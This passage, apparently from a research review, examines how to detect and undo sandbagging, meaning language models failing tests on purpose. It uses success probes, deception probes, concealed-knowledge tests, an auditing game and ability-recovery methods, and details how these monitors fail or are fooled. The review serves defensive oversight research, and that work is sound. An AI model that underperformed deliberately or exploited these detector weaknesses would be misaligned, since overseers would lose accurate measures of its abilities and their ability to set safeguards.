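z = (F − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

An honest model with a predicted 0.9 chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly should fail about 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Thirty failures would be 6.7 standard deviations above the expected number. This check might catch even a perfect imitation of a weaker model, because it compares the model with its own expected results.

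The check requires well-calibrated predictions. If the probe overestimates the model's accuracy by 10 points on a new test, an honest model will fail about 20 questions and get a z of 3.3, which looks suspicious. The probe also has to be trained on honest attempts. If the model has always sandbagged on questions about dangerous biology, a probe trained on those attempts will predict failure there. The overseer would have to train it on tasks the model has no reason to fail deliberately, and hope that it works on the others.

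### How an intention to fail could affect the probe

The probe may keep predicting success even when the model plans to give a wrong answer. If the probe measures something like how familiar the subject is, that plan needn't change its prediction, and the overseer gets a useful mismatch between the predicted success and the wrong answer.

But the predicted chance of success may fall along with the model's performance. Success probes such as those of Lugoloobi and colleagues are trained on whether the model answered correctly, not whether it could have. If an intention to fail changes the activations, the probe may correctly predict the failure, leaving no mismatch between prediction and performance. Suppose the intention moves the activations a distance δ along a unit vector v. The weighted sum in a probe with weights w then changes by δ(w·v), which is zero if w and v are at right angles.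 If the sum falls by 2, a predicted chance of 0.90 drops to 0.55.

The probe may also measure only how hard questions are for people. An intention to fail might then leave its reading unchanged, but the probe would predict little success on questions that people find hard. Tests for dangerous abilities often require expert knowledge, so they contain many such questions. Models can be good at these, as they were with the medical exam questions. Deliberate failures on them would look normal because they would match the probe's prediction.

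### An experiment to separate the possibilities

Researchers could test this on a password-locked model, one trained to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. They would train a success probe on attempts with the password, then compare its predictions on new questions with and without the password. The table shows made-up predictions for a question that people find hard but the model normally solves 90% of the time.

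| What the probe reads | Prediction when the model tries | Prediction when it fails on purpose | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The likely outcome, including a plan to fail | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Difficulty for people | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

The experiment should also include questions that people find easy but the model can't answer. Any extra text in a prompt can change the activations, so a harmless string of the same length as the password would be a useful control.

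Another comparison uses a probe on a different, trusted model. The trusted model reads the same questions, and the probe is trained to predict the suspect model's honest results from the trusted model's activations, which the suspect model's intentions can't affect. Given the results of Ashuach and colleagues, this estimate might be safer and nearly as accurate.

Searches in December 2026 found no study that applied a success or difficulty probe to a model that was failing on purpose. Taylor and colleagues list probes for hallucination and for a model's evaluation of itself among the methods they did not try.

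### Reading the answer that a model withholds

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the closest test found. The test adapts a forensic method in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and check whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

Dingeto records a model's activations at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. On questions the model knows, the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones gives a direction. Each option in a new question then gets a score r for how far its activations lie along that direction, and the sign of concealment is

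D = highest r − r of the option the model chose.

If the four options score 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.3 and the model chooses the third, D is 1.4. If all four scores are close together, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, D is small whatever it chooses.

When eight models were prompted to hide what they knew, the highest-scoring option was correct 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it was correct 28% to 40% of the time. The next table shows how well different signals separated hidden answers from unknown ones in three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The circuit-broken version was retrained to push its activations away from their usual values.

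| Model | D, AUROC | Text alone | Model's outputs | D and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to fail without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not given |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

For this test, Dingeto fitted the direction on the original model's honest answers and applied it to the version that concealed them. A success probe would need the same kind of test. Another probe, for two-option questions, scored 0.985 when Dingeto trained and tested it on concealing models, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers. The probe trained on concealing models had learned to detect the answer the model was about to give and reverse it.

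The same problem weakens a finding in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Linear probes on two models could predict the model's "true" or "false" answer under both honest and deceptive instructions. The researchers infer that the models keep the facts and change the answer in later layers. But a probe can predict an answer by detecting that the model is about to give it, even if the activations no longer contain the truth in a usable form.

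Dingeto's results suggest a useful mismatch between what models know and how they answer, since the models' knowledge remained readable while they hid it. But recognising the right option is different from expecting to solve a problem, and a long proof has no list of options to compare. The test also compared answers the models were hiding with answers they didn't know. Honest models sometimes get a question wrong despite knowing the answer, as in the car wash example, and the results don't show how often these mistakes would cause false alarms.

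There is also evidence that an intention to fail changes the activations. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that failed easy science questions on purpose. They propose that early layers encode the decision to sandbag along one direction, which a later layer uses to produce the answer. Resetting the activations along that direction, at a single layer, to their average value during honest answering restored the models' ability in 28 of 33 runs. The median run regained 96% of the lost accuracy. For example, a model that scored 90% honestly and 10% when sandbagging would recover to about 87%.

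Tan and colleagues measured this direction at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually apply success probes. The next step would be to measure the angle between this direction and a success probe's weights. If the two overlap, the probe's prediction will probably fall when the model is about to underperform deliberately.

### Probes for deception and sandbagging

Other probes are trained to detect the intention to deceive or underperform, without estimating whether the model should have succeeded. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive responses from honest ones. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on test sets that included sandbagging. It also cites a result by Boxo and colleagues, in which a sandbagging probe's AUROC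 fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intention in text. High scores may therefore depend partly on models writing out their plans, which an overseer could read without a probe.

In early tests at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Bloom and Taylor's *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, researchers prompted small models to underperform subtly on simple tasks. Deception probes were consistently good at detecting this, while a model that read the small models' reasoning seemed to do worse as the tasks got harder.

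In an informal experiment posted on a forum, probes identified prompts that invited sandbagging with 90% to 96% accuracy in each of three models. Accuracy fell to 50% and 60% when the researcher swapped probes between a Gemma model and a Qwen model. This is unsurprising, because separately trained models need not represent the same information with the same directions. A more serious problem is that only the sandbagging prompts, not the honest ones, mentioned an official evaluation, so the probes may have detected that wording.

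Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements a model believes are false. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each step, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On tasks where some agents were secretly pursuing a second goal, this gave an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

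In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, so an overseer couldn't tell from the text which was lying, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that activations can provide information that the text doesn't. However, a model can sandbag without saying anything false, for example by deliberately overlooking a software flaw. An overseer could ask it afterwards whether it had done its best, but would need separate evidence that a probe works on that question.

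### The auditing game

In the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, one team had to find the sandbaggers among five models that another team had built. Cedar was one sandbagger. A second, Oak, did badly only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt listed the available tools in the usual format.

The three honest models had features meant to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a small Llama model with inactive layers added to make it look larger. To win, the detecting team had to give both sandbaggers at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and the honest models at most 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation.

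The team got only Oak right in the first phase, when it couldn't train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct solutions. It then got Cedar and Maple right but lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%, leaving it with two correct out of five. The researchers examined some methods further after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

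| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed Cedar and made honest models look suspicious |
| Prompting for better performance | Outputs | Helped some honest models as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Outputs | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than honest models |
| Deception probes | Activations | Detected Cedar but not Oak, with false alarms |
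| Sandbagging probes | Activations | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise | Weights | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Found suspicious features, but could raise false alarms |
| Training on a solution from the same test | Training | Restored both sandbaggers' abilities, but also improved some honest models |
| Training on a solution from another test | Training | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
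| Training not to refuse requests | Training | No improvement |

Deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. The team trained them on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or dishonest character. On many tests, Cedar's probe scores were higher than an honest reference model's. After the game, the researchers found that these scores fell when they gave Cedar its password, even after accounting for whether its answers were right. But the detecting team hadn't trusted the probes enough to act on them, and had concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

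The team was cautious partly because Baobab's double negatives and habit of repeating answer options triggered the probes. Maple looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger set. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging missed Cedar's underperformance on one set of reasoning tasks. The main game had only two sandbaggers, both based on the same Llama model, so the results can't provide reliable error rates.

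Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct solutions to bring out their full ability, instead of relying on detection. Training on one solution would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it during the game. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. It adds that outside testers may not be allowed to train a model, and that good solutions are hard to write for open-ended tasks.

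### Detectors that learn something else

A sandbagging detector can score well by identifying which model wrote an answer. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers that use numerical summaries of a model's text, not its activations. The classifiers caught 89% of the sandbagging when the honest and sandbagging answers could come from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They could also tell one model's honest answers from another's, which a classifier that detected only deception shouldn't be able to do.

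Lin and colleagues found a related fault in a trusted model that rated how suspicious answers looked. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66), so it would suspect any weak model. A method that checks whether a model is consistent across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms.

Activation probes can make a similar mistake. Soopal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to fail grade-school mathematics when a prompt mentioned an audit, then trained a probe to distinguish this model from the original. The probe separated the two perfectly on new questions, but it also flagged 99% of examples from two models that had received similar training without sandbagging, because it had learned to recognise the extra training.

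The researchers trained a fairer probe to distinguish the sandbagger from an honest model trained on the same prompts with correct answers. It worked on that pair, but its AUROC was only 0.13, 0.16 and 0.49 on three new pairs trained with different random seeds. When they trained the probe on four pairs at a time and tested it on a fifth, it met their standard, an AUROC of at least 0.9 with at most 10% false alarms, in only one of five tests. One test was unfair because training had failed to produce a sandbagger, but the probe still failed at least three of the other four.

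Awareness of a test can also look like sandbagging. In a pre-registered experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an independent researcher found a direction that separated prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as ordinary use, with an AUROC of about 0.81 on new wordings. Steering along this direction changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, no more than steering along random directions did. The direction was also close to chance at predicting which questions the model would fail on purpose. The steering was weak, so stronger steering might have had an effect. But an alarm based on this direction would mostly go off when the model noticed a test, which honest models can do too.

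Even a probe that avoids these errors may fail against a model that has learned to evade it.

### Recovering hidden ability

Once a detector flags a case, the overseer can check whether the model has the ability it failed to show. An early method adds random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it can make a sandbagging model perform better if it disrupts the cause of the underperformance before it damages the ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues report that adding noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, a 120-billion-parameter model.

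The method gave less clear results in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. At those ratios, a model scoring 40% without noise would rise to about 44% if it was sandbagging and 42% if it wasn't, which is too small a difference to judge a single model by. Picking the best of several noise levels also tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance.

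Newer methods are more precise. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared attention heads in four models when the models answered honestly and when they were told to fail. They grouped heads whose outputs varied together across questions, then switched off those that had lost the most connections within their group during sandbagging. This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and lowered accuracy when the models answered honestly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

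Niyigaba and colleagues' method and Tan and colleagues' single-layer reset both require examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging. An auditor who could already make a suspect model answer every question honestly would need neither method. The methods would be more useful if a correction found on a harmless test also worked on a dangerous one. Tan and colleagues found similar recovery on a second set of science questions, but those questions resembled the first set. The single-layer reset also failed on circuit-broken models.

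Success on test models may also overstate how well these methods would work on a model that sandbags without being trained or told to. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that hidden knowledge was too easy to recover from earlier test models for success to be informative about harder cases. They also point out that failure to recover an ability doesn't necessarily mean the method is weak, because the model may have lost the ability.

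A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back, because honest models also improve with training. Training on one correct solution raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, and it raised the honest reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by as much. The gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak improved by 35 points on the hacking challenges after training but by only 13 when given its password, so most of the gain from training was probably ordinary learning.

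Better evidence would be a failure that depends on something irrelevant to the task. The overseer could give the model the same questions with and without signs that it is being tested, and repeat the comparison on an honest model. If only the suspected model did worse when those signs were present, a general lack of skill couldn't explain the difference. That still wouldn't show the failure was deliberate, since training can make a model fail in certain settings without any intent to underperform. But a developer deciding on safeguards should use the higher score whether or not the failure was deliberate.
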